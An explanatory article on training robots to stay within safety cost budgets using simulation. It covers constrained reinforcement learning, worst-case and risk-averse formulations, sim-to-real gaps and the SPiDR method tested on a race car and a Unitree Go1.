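# Training robots to be cautious with simulation and real-world data, and what the caution costs

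## What does it mean to train a robot to be cautious?

Training a robot to be cautious means teaching it to do a task while keeping unsafe events, such as collisions and falls, below a limit that engineers set in advance. Engineers do most of the training in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, and then run the result on a physical robot. The central question is whether behavior that was safe in the simulator is still safe on the physical robot.

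A robot learns a *policy*, the rule that maps what it senses to what it does, usually through *reinforcement learning*. The robot acts and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher the better it is doing the task, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that later attempts get a higher reward. Because the robot learns by trial and error, most attempts early in training fail.

Simulation makes the errors harmless, and it is also fast. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025). In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. A single physical robot making 50 decisions a second would have to run continuously for about 46 days to gather as much experience, and somebody would have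 to pick it up after every fall.

The drawback of simulation is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the robot and its surroundings behave in the simulator and in reality. Simulators never reproduce friction, motor delay and sensor noise exactly. The most common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means training across many simulated versions of the world so that the policy has to cope with all of them. For a walking humanoid, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied the floor friction, random pushes to the body, and errors in the estimated centre of mass and joint positions. For a small drone, they varied thrust, drag and command delays. Running the policy on the real robot without further learning is called *zero-shot transfer*. After the transfer, a robot may still perform its task well but no longer do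 so safely, so skill and safety need to be measured separately.

### Turning caution into numbers

To train a robot to be cautious, someone has to choose events that a computer can count and give each one a number, called its *cost*, because an algorithm can't optimise an instruction like "be careful" directly. Typical events are a collision, a fall, a contact force or speed above a threshold, or coming within a set distance of a person.

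A definition of safety can be very specific, as it is for the humanoid of Mestres and colleagues. While it walks, the robot counts as safe only if its base stays at least 0.67 m above the floor, it leans no more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) sideways and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) forwards or backwards, and its centre of pressure lies within the area that its feet span. When it squats, its base must stay at least 0.4 m above the floor, and when it crawls, neither its base nor its head may rise above 0.2 m. The cost can also vary within the safe region, as it does in the version that Mestres and colleagues used for training, which encourages the robot to keep away from the edge of that region.

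Definitions like these are narrow. A humanoid that stays upright but swings an arm into a bystander incurs no cost under the walking rule. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, defines safety much more broadly. It counts damage to objects and to the robot itself, steps done in the wrong order, misread instructions, and states from which the task can no longer recover as safety failures. Much of that is hard to detect in a simulator. A claim that a policy is safe therefore covers only the events that the chosen definition includes.

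### A penalty or a budget

Once there is a cost, the obvious move is to subtract it from the reward, multiplied by some weight. The alternative is to leave the reward alone and set a *cost budget*, the largest total cost that the policy may run up, on average, over a run. The standard formulation of this second idea is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP):

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

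Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, and d is the budget. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Discounting is convenient for the learning algorithm, but with γ at 0.99, a collision at the end of a 500-step run counts less than 1% as much as the same collision at the start.

A delivery robot shows why the choice between penalty and budget matters. Suppose that it has two ways of driving. Fast, it makes 10 deliveries an hour with 0.5 near-collisions. Slow, it makes 6 deliveries with 0.05 near-collisions. (These are made-up figures, and the example ignores discounting.)

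With a penalty weight w, fast driving scores 10 − 0.5w and slow driving scores 6 − 0.05w. The two are equal when w = 4/0.45, or about 8.9. Below that weight the best policy is always to drive fast, and above it the best policy is always to drive slowly. At that weight every mixture of the two scores the same, so a designer who would accept 0.1 near-collisions an hour can't choose a weight that makes a policy with that rate score higher than all the others.

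A budget of 0.1 limits the robot's cost directly. If the robot drives fast for a share p of the time, its cost is 0.5p + 0.05(1 − p), which reaches 0.1 when p is one ninth. The robot therefore drives fast about 11% of the time and makes 6.4 deliveries an hour.

The effect of the penalty also depends on factors unrelated to safety. If a shorter route raises the slow rate from 6 deliveries to 7, the switching point drops from 8.9 to about 6.7. A robot with a penalty weight of 8 then changes from always driving fast to always driving slowly, even though near-collisions are considered no worse than before. Under the budget, it still drives fast 11% of the time.

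Real robots usually have a range of speeds, which makes the jump less abrupt. If the trade-off is smooth, a well-chosen weight can produce an intermediate speed. In simulated squatting, Mestres and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with an added safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method on both safety and reward, provided that the weight was right. But the right weight was "very task-dependent", with no clear way to choose it beforehand, and in the drone task larger penalties made training unstable. The case for a budget is therefore mainly that designers can find the right setting more easily, rather than that it achieves better results. *Position* (2025) recommends constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning, not just in robotics.

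Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give another reason for keeping the two numbers separate in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. If they are combined into a single score, a policy can earn a high total by doing harm, as long as the harm gains more reward than it loses in penalties. A separate budget prevents a robot from making up for extra collisions with extra deliveries, but only for harms that the cost counts, and only once the budget has been used up.

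### How a solver keeps to the budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no place for a budget, so the training algorithm needs an addition. The commonest one is the *primal-dual* method, which goes back to the penalty but lets the weight move. The weight, or Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on cost:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and estimate its average cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus price times cost.
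3. If the cost was over the budget, raise the price in proportion to the excess. If it was under, lower the price, though never below zero.
4. Repeat.

In the delivery example, suppose the penalty weight starts at zero and changes each round by the amount the policy is over or under budget. Suppose too that the policy switches at once to whichever speed scores better. Fast driving exceeds the budget by 0.4, so the weight rises by 0.4 a round and reaches 9.2 after 23 rounds, when slow driving scores better. Slow driving is under budget by 0.05, so the weight then falls by 0.05 a round until it drops below 8.9 and the policy switches back to fast driving. From then on, the policy alternates between one fast round and eight slow ones. One round in nine is the 11% that the budget allows, so the solver has found the right mixture without anyone working out the right weight.

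If the penalty weight on cost had started at 20, the robot would have driven slowly for 223 rounds before the weight fell far enough for it to speed up. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, object to primal-dual methods mainly because of this delay and the methods' sensitivity to the starting weight and to how fast the weight changes. Their method, constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), uses no penalty weight. In each round it estimates the cost of the current policy. If the estimate is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step towards more reward. If not, it takes one step towards less cost and ignores the reward for that round. With several budgets, it picks any one that the policy exceeds and reduces the corresponding cost. At the end it draws a policy at random from those that passed the check.

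For the delivery robot, CRPO might start with all-slow driving and add a little fast driving each round while the estimated cost is within the budget. Somewhere past 11% fast driving, the estimate exceeds the budget and the next step reduces fast driving, so the policy hovers around the limit.

Xu and colleagues also proved how quickly a version of CRPO converges. After T rounds, both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are at most proportional to 1/√T. The best comparable guarantee they cite for a primal-dual method has the excess cost shrinking only as 1/T^¼. To cut the bound on excess cost tenfold, CRPO needs 100 times as many rounds and the primal-dual method needs 10,000 times as many. These are worst-case bounds, and researchers still use the older method. In 2025, As and colleagues used both kinds of solver because both gave strong results and were easy to implement.

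Newer solvers try to keep every intermediate policy near the budget, as well as the final one. At each update, the method of Mestres and colleagues takes the step closest to the best one for reward that still satisfies a condition on cost, and that condition tightens as the spare budget runs out. In simulated squatting, it was safer than a primal-dual method and earned very similar reward. A few hundred reckless rounds do no damage in a simulator, so only the final policy matters there, but the intermediate policies also matter if the robot continues learning on hardware, where a reckless round can do damage.

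### Average, worst runs and every moment

A CMDP budget limits an average, and an average can hide a great deal. Let the cost now measure how severe an accident is, so that 0.1 is a light brush against a door frame and 50 is a crash at full speed. Two policies each make 1,000 runs under a budget of 0.1:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | cost of 0.1 in every run | cost of 0 in 998 runs, 50 in the other two |
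| Average cost per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average over the worst 1% of runs | 0.1 | 10 |
| Highest cost in any run | 0.1 | 50 |

Both policies meet the budget exactly, so a constraint on average cost does not favour A over B. Domain randomisation also averages over simulated worlds. If nine simulated floors in ten are dry, with a cost of 0.05, and the tenth is wet, with a cost of 0.5, the average is 0.095 and the policy meets its budget, even though its cost in a building with wet floors would be five times that budget.

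Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show the same thing with a very small problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. At each step there are two actions. One earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage, and the other ends the run. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times and then ends the run. If damage only has to *average* no more than 5 units, the best policy without memory of past steps takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. At that probability, damage averages 5 units, but about one run in six does none and about one in 38 does at least 20 units, four times the limit. This policy is optimal for the problem as posed, so the high-damage runs don't come from a failure of learning.

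A stricter limit applies only to the worst runs. It uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains as the average result in the worst share of cases (third row of the table). Limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of runs to 1 would rule out policy B but not policy A. It would still allow a policy that crashed once in 1,000 runs at a severity of 10, because the other nine runs in the worst 1% would bring the average down.

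The strictest limits allow no exceptions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one that requires the total cost of a run to stay under a cap with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this alongside a ban on entering certain states and a limit on the cost at every time step. A cap on the total lets a robot arm press too hard for a moment and make up for it later, but a limit at every step does not. *Saute RL* (2022) describes the cap with probability 1 as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR.

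That strength makes learning harder. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy which reacts only to the present situation is not enough in general to get the best reward under a cap. The policy also has to keep track of how much of its allowance is left. The learner has to know every possible transition to be sure that something will never happen, so their method needs enough samples to see each one at least once. That number grows as the rarest transition gets rarer. For a toy world of 100 states and 10 actions, in which the rarest transition has one chance in 10,000, their formula gives about 150,000 samples of every combination of state and action for 95% confidence. A real robot has a continuum of states, and samples from a simulator will never include an accident that the simulator cannot produce.

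A compromise between limiting the average number of violations and forbidding them entirely is to limit the *chance* of any violation in a run. For example, at least 95% of runs might have to stay inside the safe region from start to finish. This is probably closest to what people mean when they call a robot safe. Mestres and colleagues tried to enforce such a limit but found that learning tended to stall, possibly because a single pass or fail for a whole run gives the algorithm so little information. They went back to limiting the average, with a very small budget. If the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of runs can contain one, because every run that does adds at least 1 to the count. However, this budget also rules out some policies that the 95% rule would accept. A robot that falls in one run out of 1,000 and then lies on the floor for 100 unsafe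 steps has an expected count of 0.1, twice the budget, although its chance of a violation is only 0.1%, far below the 5% limit.

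## Why can a robot that is safe in simulation be unsafe in reality?

Training algorithms usually measure cost in the simulator, so a cost budget limits only the robot's simulated behavior. The same policy can have a very different cost on the physical robot, because simulators model some of the physics inaccurately and training tends to produce policies that are sensitive to those errors.

### What simulators get wrong

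Contact is especially hard to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction changes with sliding speed, but simulators save computing time by treating most bodies as rigid and most contacts as points or simple springs. Simulating soft ground takes so much computation that engineers often train walking robots only on flat, rigid floors. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) say in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that policies trained this way fail on carpet and grass. Similarly, an object that stays put in a simulated robot hand may slip out of a real one.

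Simulated motors often deliver whatever torque the policy commands, instantly. In a real motor, the current takes time to build up, so the torque from a sudden command is late and weakened. According to Bao and colleagues, policies trained without this lag are often too aggressive or badly timed, and become unstable on the robot. Even a short delay can cause a collision. A robot moving at 2 m/s with an unmodelled delay of 50 milliseconds travels an extra 10 cm before it starts to brake. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) points out that in a robot hand, unmodelled motor behaviour also makes the same command produce a different force.

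Simulators rarely model the battery either. The voltage available to drive current through a motor is the supply voltage minus a back-voltage that rises with speed. Suppose a motor on a 24-volt battery spins fast enough to generate 14.4 volts of back-voltage, which leaves 9.6 volts. If the battery sags by 10%, to 21.6 volts, that leaves 7.2 volts, and the maximum torque falls by 25%. Batteries sag most under heavy load, so a legged robot may lose torque just as it tries to catch itself after a stumble.

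In simulation a policy can also read the robot's exact position and speed, but a real robot has to estimate them from noisy, delayed sensors. Adding noise during training helps only if it resembles the real noise. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators use random errors of a fixed typical size, while real errors depend on the surface and persist from one reading to the next. If a depth camera has independent errors of about 5 cm in each frame, averaging 25 frames reduces the error to about 1 cm, so stopping 3 cm short of an obstacle is reasonably safe. But if the camera is pointing at a glass door and every frame is off by the same 5 cm, averaging doesn't help and the robot can hit the door.

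People are even harder to simulate. Simulated people usually follow preset paths or react to the robot in simple ways, which a policy can learn to exploit. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, for example, the policy can drive straight at them without penalty. Simulated rooms also leave out details such as cables and cupboard handles, which a real robot arm can hit. Even safeguards can cause problems if the policy hasn't trained with them. Engineers often add virtual walls or an automatic stop for lost communications to the real robot but not to the simulator.

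Surveys present most of these as typical failures rather than documented accidents. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) says that accurate modelling and calibration can often reduce differences in robot shape and joint limits, but that friction, motor delay and deformation are harder to deal with. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends finding these harder errors by sending the same commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing how they move.

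### How training makes small errors matter

If taking more risk brings more reward, a reward-maximising policy uses up its whole risk budget and leaves no margin for error. The delivery robot from the previous section drives fast 11% of the time because that brings it exactly to its budget of 0.1 near-collisions an hour. If fast driving in the real building causes 0.6 near-collisions an hour instead of 0.5, the total rises to 0.111 and the robot is over budget. A robot that always drove slowly would have 0.05 near-collisions an hour and would stay within budget even if that number doubled.

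As and colleagues prove that a robot that is safe in simulation can be unsafe in reality even when the simulator is very accurate. In their example, a robot makes one decision and then stays permanently in one of two states. The first state gives one unit of reward and one unit of cost at every step, and the second gives neither. With a simulator error of 0.01, the robot's chance of reaching the first state in simulation is 0.51 if it takes the bold action and 0.50 if it takes the mild one. The budget is set to what the bold action costs in simulation, so the reward-maximising policy always chooses the bold action. In reality both probabilities are 0.01 higher, so the bold action exceeds the budget and only the mild action meets it.

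Domain randomisation doesn't help here, because every simulated world has the same error. The excess is only about 2% of the budget, but it rises to 33% with an error of 0.25, the largest the example allows.

Training also favours policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. An algorithm that compares many policies by their simulated scores will tend to select those whose scores are too high. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the *simulation optimisation bias*:

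bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

Here θ is the numbers that define a policy, and ξ is the physical properties of a world, such as its friction. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected reward in that world, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average reward over n randomly drawn worlds. Each "max" picks the best policy, and E averages over the random worlds. The first term is therefore the score that training produces, on average, and the second is the best score that any single policy could achieve across all the worlds.

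Suppose that half of all floors are grippy and half are slippery. Gait A scores 11 on grippy floors and 9 on slippery ones, and gait B does the reverse, so each averages 10. If the simulator has one randomly chosen floor, training selects the gait that suits that floor. This gait scores 11 in simulation but averages 10 in reality, a bias of 1. With two randomly chosen floors, the simulated score is 11 if they are the same type and 10 if they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the simulated score averages 10.5 and the bias falls to 0.5.

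Muratore and colleagues show that adding simulated worlds never increases the bias on average. They decided when to stop training by estimating how far a policy fell short of the best one, then ran the resulting policies on two real balancing machines with no further learning. But extra worlds correct only for having sampled too few. If every simulated motor responds instantly, adding a thousand more worlds does not fix that inaccuracy. In 2025, Aljalbout and colleagues still warned that policies can score well by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies.

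The formula is about reward, but selection affects cost in a similar way. Among policies close to the budget, those whose cost the simulator underestimates are more likely to pass than those whose cost it overestimates.

### What an average over simulated worlds hides

A policy can meet a cost budget on average across the simulated worlds and still exceed it in some of them. If its cost is 2 on grippy floors and 8 on slippery ones, and training uses each kind half the time, its average cost of 5 meets a budget of 5. But a robot using that policy in a building with slippery floors has a cost of 8 on every run.

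The result also depends on the mix of simulated worlds the designers choose. If four in five have grippy floors, the same policy averages 3.2. It then appears to have 1.8 to spare, and further training can use up that margin by making the robot faster and less careful.

A policy with memory can do better, because it may be able to identify the kind of floor it is on from a few slips at the start of a run. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the reward earned by the best such policy with that of a policy designed for the real world. It proves that over a run of H steps the loss in reward grows roughly as √H at most, whereas in the worst case a policy's loss could grow as fast as H. If H goes from 100 to 10,000, √H goes only from 10 to 100.

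That result is less reassuring for safety than for performance. Chen and colleagues assume that the real world is one of the simulated ones, and that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. A fall that breaks a leg violates the second assumption, and they show that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H.

The theorem also covers only reward. A policy that recognises a slippery floor can slow down, but a limit on average safety cost doesn't require it to. If speed earns more reward per unit of safety cost on slippery floors than on grippy ones, the best policy within that limit will take its risks on the slippery floors.

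### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

As and colleagues put a limit on the difference in Lemma 4.1 of the SPiDR paper. In slightly simplified notation, it states:

C_real(π) ≤ E[C_ξ(π)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) × E[D_ξ(s, a)]

- C_real(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π on the real robot, and C_ξ(π) is its expected discounted cost in simulated world ξ.
- E[C_ξ(π)] is the average of that cost over the simulated worlds, which is the quantity that ordinary domain randomisation keeps within the budget.
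- D_ξ(s, a) is the model error when the robot is in state s and takes action a. It is the *Wasserstein distance* between the next states that world ξ predicts and the ones that really follow. If the simulator always puts a foot down at 0.5 m and it always lands at 0.6 m, the distance is 0.1.
- E[D_ξ(s, a)] averages that error over the simulated worlds and over the states and actions that the policy encounters in them, with early steps counting more.
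- L is the *Lipschitz constant*, the most that the expected future cost on the real robot can change for each unit of distance between two starting states.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

The proof adds up the extra cost from each step. At each step, a model error of D can put the robot in a state whose expected future cost is up to L × D higher than the simulator's prediction. The steps are discounted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and these factors add up to γ/(1 − γ).

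If L = 0.5 and the average model error is 0.1, the extra term for γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.45. For γ = 0.99, it is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 4.95, which is 11 times as large. Guaranteeing a real cost of at most 5 therefore requires a simulated cost of at most 4.55 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Even γ = 0.99 gives most of the weight to roughly the next 100 steps, which is only two seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second.

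Part of the increase comes from adding up cost over more steps. If the budget also rose tenfold, to 50, the extra term would take up about 10% of it, much the same share as before. But L often rises too, because a stumble can affect the cost of every later step. If L also rose tenfold, to 5, the extra term would be 49.5, almost the whole budget.

The lemma gives an upper limit, so the real cost may be much lower. Engineers can't calculate the limit from simulation alone, because L and D both depend on how the real robot behaves. L can be very large near a hazard such as the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres separate a safe step from a fall.

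The lemma also assumes that the simulator and the real world have the same states and cost function, and that the policy receives the true state. It therefore covers errors in friction or mass, but not a misleading camera or a person missing from the simulator. The model error is averaged over the states the policy visits, so a policy can lower the limit by avoiding states that the simulator models badly. The SPiDR training method is based on this idea.

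### When the task transfers but its safety does not

Aljalbout and colleagues define the *performance gap* as the absolute difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. Engineers can calculate the same difference for expected cost, and either gap can be close to zero while the other is large.

Kim and colleagues make this point about robots that handle objects, in an analysis of existing research. They warn that "a policy that transfers task success may still transfer an invalid safety assumption". Such a policy may put objects in the right place but press harder than the force limit allows. It may avoid collisions but no longer leave room to recover from a mistake, or finish the task while its safety interventions come too late.

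Suppose a robot hand puts a cup on a table by pushing down until it is 2 mm past the point of contact. If the simulated surface gives way by 1 mm for every 5 newtons, the force is 10 newtons. If the real surface is four times as stiff, the same movement produces 40 newtons. The cup ends up in the right place both times, so the success rate is unchanged. But one of the tests that Kim and colleagues describe fails any trial in which the force exceeds 30 newtons for three steps in a row, so the real robot could fail that test every time.

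The simulator's definition of success can be wrong. *Physical AI* gives the example of a part that counts as correctly inserted because it has reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. A low success rate on hardware also does not necessarily mean that a robot is unsafe, because the failures can include attempts where it detected a problem and stopped before doing harm.

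Engineers therefore have to measure unsafe events directly on the real robot to find out whether safety has transferred from simulation. This can require extra equipment. A simulator can report every collision exactly, but a real arm without force or touch sensors may brush against a person and record nothing.

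## How can caution be trained using simulation alone?

Engineers who can't yet run a policy on the real robot can still train it to leave a margin for the simulator's mistakes. They can keep its cost within the budget on average across many simulated worlds, or even in the worst of those worlds. Alternatively, they can add a *pessimism penalty*, an extra cost for actions whose outcome differs from one simulated world to another. Averaging is the easiest to train but protects least. Planning for the worst world protects more but is hard to compute. The penalty is meant to give similar protection with ordinary training methods.

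### The average world and the worst one

Suppose that a delivery robot may have to carry heavy loads or drive on wet floors, and its designers don't know which. These invented figures give its deliveries and near-collisions per hour:

| | Heavy load | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast driving | 7 deliveries, 0.1 near-collisions | 9 deliveries, 0.5 near-collisions |
| Slow driving | 5 deliveries, 0.02 near-collisions | 6 deliveries, 0.08 near-collisions |

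If training uses both worlds equally, a budget of 0.1 near-collisions an hour, averaged over the two, lets the robot drive fast 20% of the time, which causes 0.164 near-collisions an hour on wet floors. To stay within the budget on wet floors too, the robot can drive fast only about 5% of the time, which reduces its average deliveries across the two worlds from 6.0 to 5.6 an hour.

Averaging over more varied simulated worlds does not necessarily help. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still exceeded its budget when they tested it in a second, more realistic simulator.

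The worst-case version of the CMDP replaces both averages:

maximise min J_P(π) subject to max C_P(π) ≤ d

J_P(π) and C_P(π) are the expected reward and cost of policy π in world P. The minimum and the maximum are both taken over the *uncertainty set*, the worlds that the designers consider plausible. For each policy, the minimum is its lowest expected reward in any of these worlds, and training looks for the policy with the highest minimum. The constraint requires the policy to keep its expected cost within budget in every world in the set. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) allows the set to be finite or infinite. If the real world lies outside the set, meeting the constraint doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within budget there.

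### Why the worst case is hard to train for

In the table, the heavy load is worse for reward and the wet floor is worse for cost, so running an ordinary CMDP solver in one bad world isn't enough.

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) gives a formulation that uses a single world, the one with the lowest reward. For the delivery robot, that is the world with the heavy load, where always driving fast causes only 0.1 near-collisions an hour. The resulting policy always drives fast, and on wet floors it causes five times the permitted number of near-collisions. Bossens notes that the formulation could instead use the world with the highest cost, which here means the most near-collisions. That would keep the robot safe, but training would then measure its reward only on wet floors, where it makes the most deliveries.

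Solving the full problem means tracking two worst-case worlds, one for reward and one for cost, and either can change when the policy does. This complicates the primal-dual method, which normally treats reward minus a multiplier times cost as a single score that the robot collects as it moves. Here the reward and cost come from different worlds, so no single simulated run contains both.

As and colleagues describe two advances in the theory. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as a game and prove that their primal-dual algorithm converges to a safe policy. Kitamura and colleagues prove guarantees for both safety and reward. But As and colleagues say that such methods usually require substantial changes to training software, so few engineers use them in practice.

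A common simplification makes the worst world easier to find but less realistic. An early attempt to bring worst-case constraints to simulated robots, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020), describes it as letting "nature" choose the worst outcome separately for every state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that standard solution methods for worst-case reward apply directly when the uncertainty set has this property, called *rectangularity*. For the delivery robot, rectangularity would allow the floor to be slippery whenever the robot drives fast and grippy whenever it drives slowly. Real floors don't change with the robot's speed in this way, so the policy may be more cautious than any real floor requires.

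### Giving more weight to the bad worlds

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a method that is more cautious than training for the average case but less cautious than training for the worst. RAMU starts from a probability distribution over possible worlds. For each state and action, it combines the expected future costs in those worlds using a *risk measure*, a weighted average that gives higher costs more weight. For reward, it gives more weight to the worlds where the robot earns least.

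Suppose five equally likely worlds have expected future costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The plain average is 4 and the worst case is 10. CVaR, one of the risk measures that RAMU can use, gives 7 when it averages the worst 40% of worlds. Another option, the Wang transform, has an adjustable setting η. It gives the plain average when η is 0. When η is about 0.84, it puts half of the total weight on the costliest fifth of the worlds, which here is the one with a cost of 10.

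Queeney and Benosman prove that using such a risk measure is equivalent to letting an adversary change the probabilities of the worlds within certain limits. For the CVaR in this example, the adversary may multiply any probability by up to 2.5. The most harmful choice gives the worlds with costs of 4 and 10 a probability of one half each, so the average cost is again 7. RAMU calculates this average directly from the risk measure, so it doesn't have to solve a max-min problem. Reward and cost have separate weights, so their worst worlds can differ. However, the adversary can't give any weight to a world whose original probability was zero.

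In simulated control tasks, *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compared RAMU with a method that plans for the worst-case environment instead of reweighting a distribution. The worst-case method stayed within the safety limit in 87% of the test environments and RAMU in 80%, but RAMU earned slightly more reward. RAMU did much worse in a 2025 hardware test, described below.

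### Disturbing the robot's actions

Altering the robot's commands during training can also prepare it for unknown physics. If a wheel slips, the robot moves as though it had received a different command, so a policy that copes with altered commands may also cope with a slippery floor. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) tries this with a policy called a *guide*, which first learns to move around safely without a task. The guide then supervises a second policy, the *student*, while the student learns a task in an environment with different physics.

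At each step of the guide's training, the robot carries out a mixture of the guide's action (weight 1 − α) and a disturbance (weight α). The disturbance is either random noise or the action of an adversary that tries to maximise the cost. A third version adds no disturbance and instead rewards the guide for behaving less predictably.

Their safety theorem assumes that the two environments allow the same actions, that states of the new environment can be translated into states of the old one without losing safety-relevant information, and that the possible versions of the new physics differ from one another by no more than a fixed amount. If these assumptions hold and the budget in training is no larger than the budget afterwards, there is a distance δ such that a guide that is safe in every world within δ of the training simulator is also safe in the new environment.

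The proof makes δ large enough to include every possible version of the new environment, but doesn't give its value. Zubia and colleagues say that δ can be related theoretically to the disturbance weight α only in specific cases. If δ is very large, there may be no policy that is safe across that whole range of environments.

All the tests took place in simulation, including those that stand in for the real world. A small robot drove around hazards in 64 simulated worlds, one for each combination of eight masses and eight friction levels. Mass and friction each ranged from half to one and a half times the training value. The table gives the highest expected cost in any of the 64 worlds for some of the guides trained with random noise.

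| Task | Budget | No noise | α = 0.12 | α = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 873.5 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 842.8 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable vases | 25 | 536.9 | 89.7 | 859.0 |

Zubia and colleagues warn that these costs come from a single batch of guides, so they do not show which α is best. They do show how hard the worst case is, since only two of the 45 guides whose costs the paper lists stayed within budget in all 64 worlds. Both had trained with random noise on the easiest task.

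A guide that drives safely is not always a good supervisor. In the one-hazard task, one type of student supervised by the α = 0.29 guide had a 195% higher cost in its first round of training, in the worst world, than if it had learned alone. One possible reason is that the guide takes over only after the student has incurred a cost, and may then face situations it would never have entered itself. In the five-hazard task, however, a student supervised by the α = 0.29 guide was almost completely safe from the start, with the robot's mass raised by half and friction halved.

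### Charging for disagreement

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomisation and changes only the cost. It works as follows:

1. Draw many simulated worlds at random and run the current policy in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to n further simulated worlds, called the *ensemble*, and record the next state that each one predicts.
3. Calculate the variance of the n predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, and add the variances together. Call the sum v.
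4. Replace the ordinary cost c with c + λv, where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Use any CMDP solver to maximise reward while keeping the average of this new cost within the original budget.

For example, suppose a car is moving at 2 m/s. An ensemble of four simulated worlds, which differ in how strongly the motor responds, predicts the car's position half a second later. No collision occurs, so the ordinary cost is zero.

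| | Predicted distance (m) | Predicted speed (m/s) | Sum of variances | Penalty with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| Light throttle | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 2.00, 2.04, 2.08, 2.12 | 0.0021 | 0.021 |

For full throttle, the variance is 0.003 for distance and 0.05 for speed. The predictions are five times as spread out as those for light throttle, and because variance is the square of the spread, the penalty is 25 times as large. Ignoring discounting, ten such steps at full throttle would use up 5.3 units of the budget even if the car touched nothing, while ten at light throttle would use up 0.2. The policy can still use full throttle where the extra reward justifies it, but it has to use less of the budget elsewhere.

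The method never searches for a worst world, and it leaves the reward unchanged. A large ensemble isn't necessary either. In three simulated walking and running tasks, As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 worlds. With eight or more, the policy stayed within budget in all three tasks, and further increases had little effect on reward. Up to 32 worlds, training took only slightly longer than plain domain randomisation. (With one world there is nothing to disagree with, so the penalty is zero.)

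SPiDR also works when the policy sees only camera images, because the penalty can still use the simulator's exact state during training. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, it met the budget and took about 33 minutes to train instead of 30.

### Results on two real robots

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They gave each policy five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

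The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Its cost for hitting an obstacle was its kinetic energy, so doubling the speed of a crash quadrupled the cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step in which any joint was near the end of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs hit each other, causing falls or damage. One reason As and colleagues chose this cost is that the real robot measures its joint positions reliably.

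On both robots, plain domain randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots. The Go1 results were similar with a different learning algorithm.

Despite its extra caution, SPiDR achieved a higher reward on the car than plain domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality.

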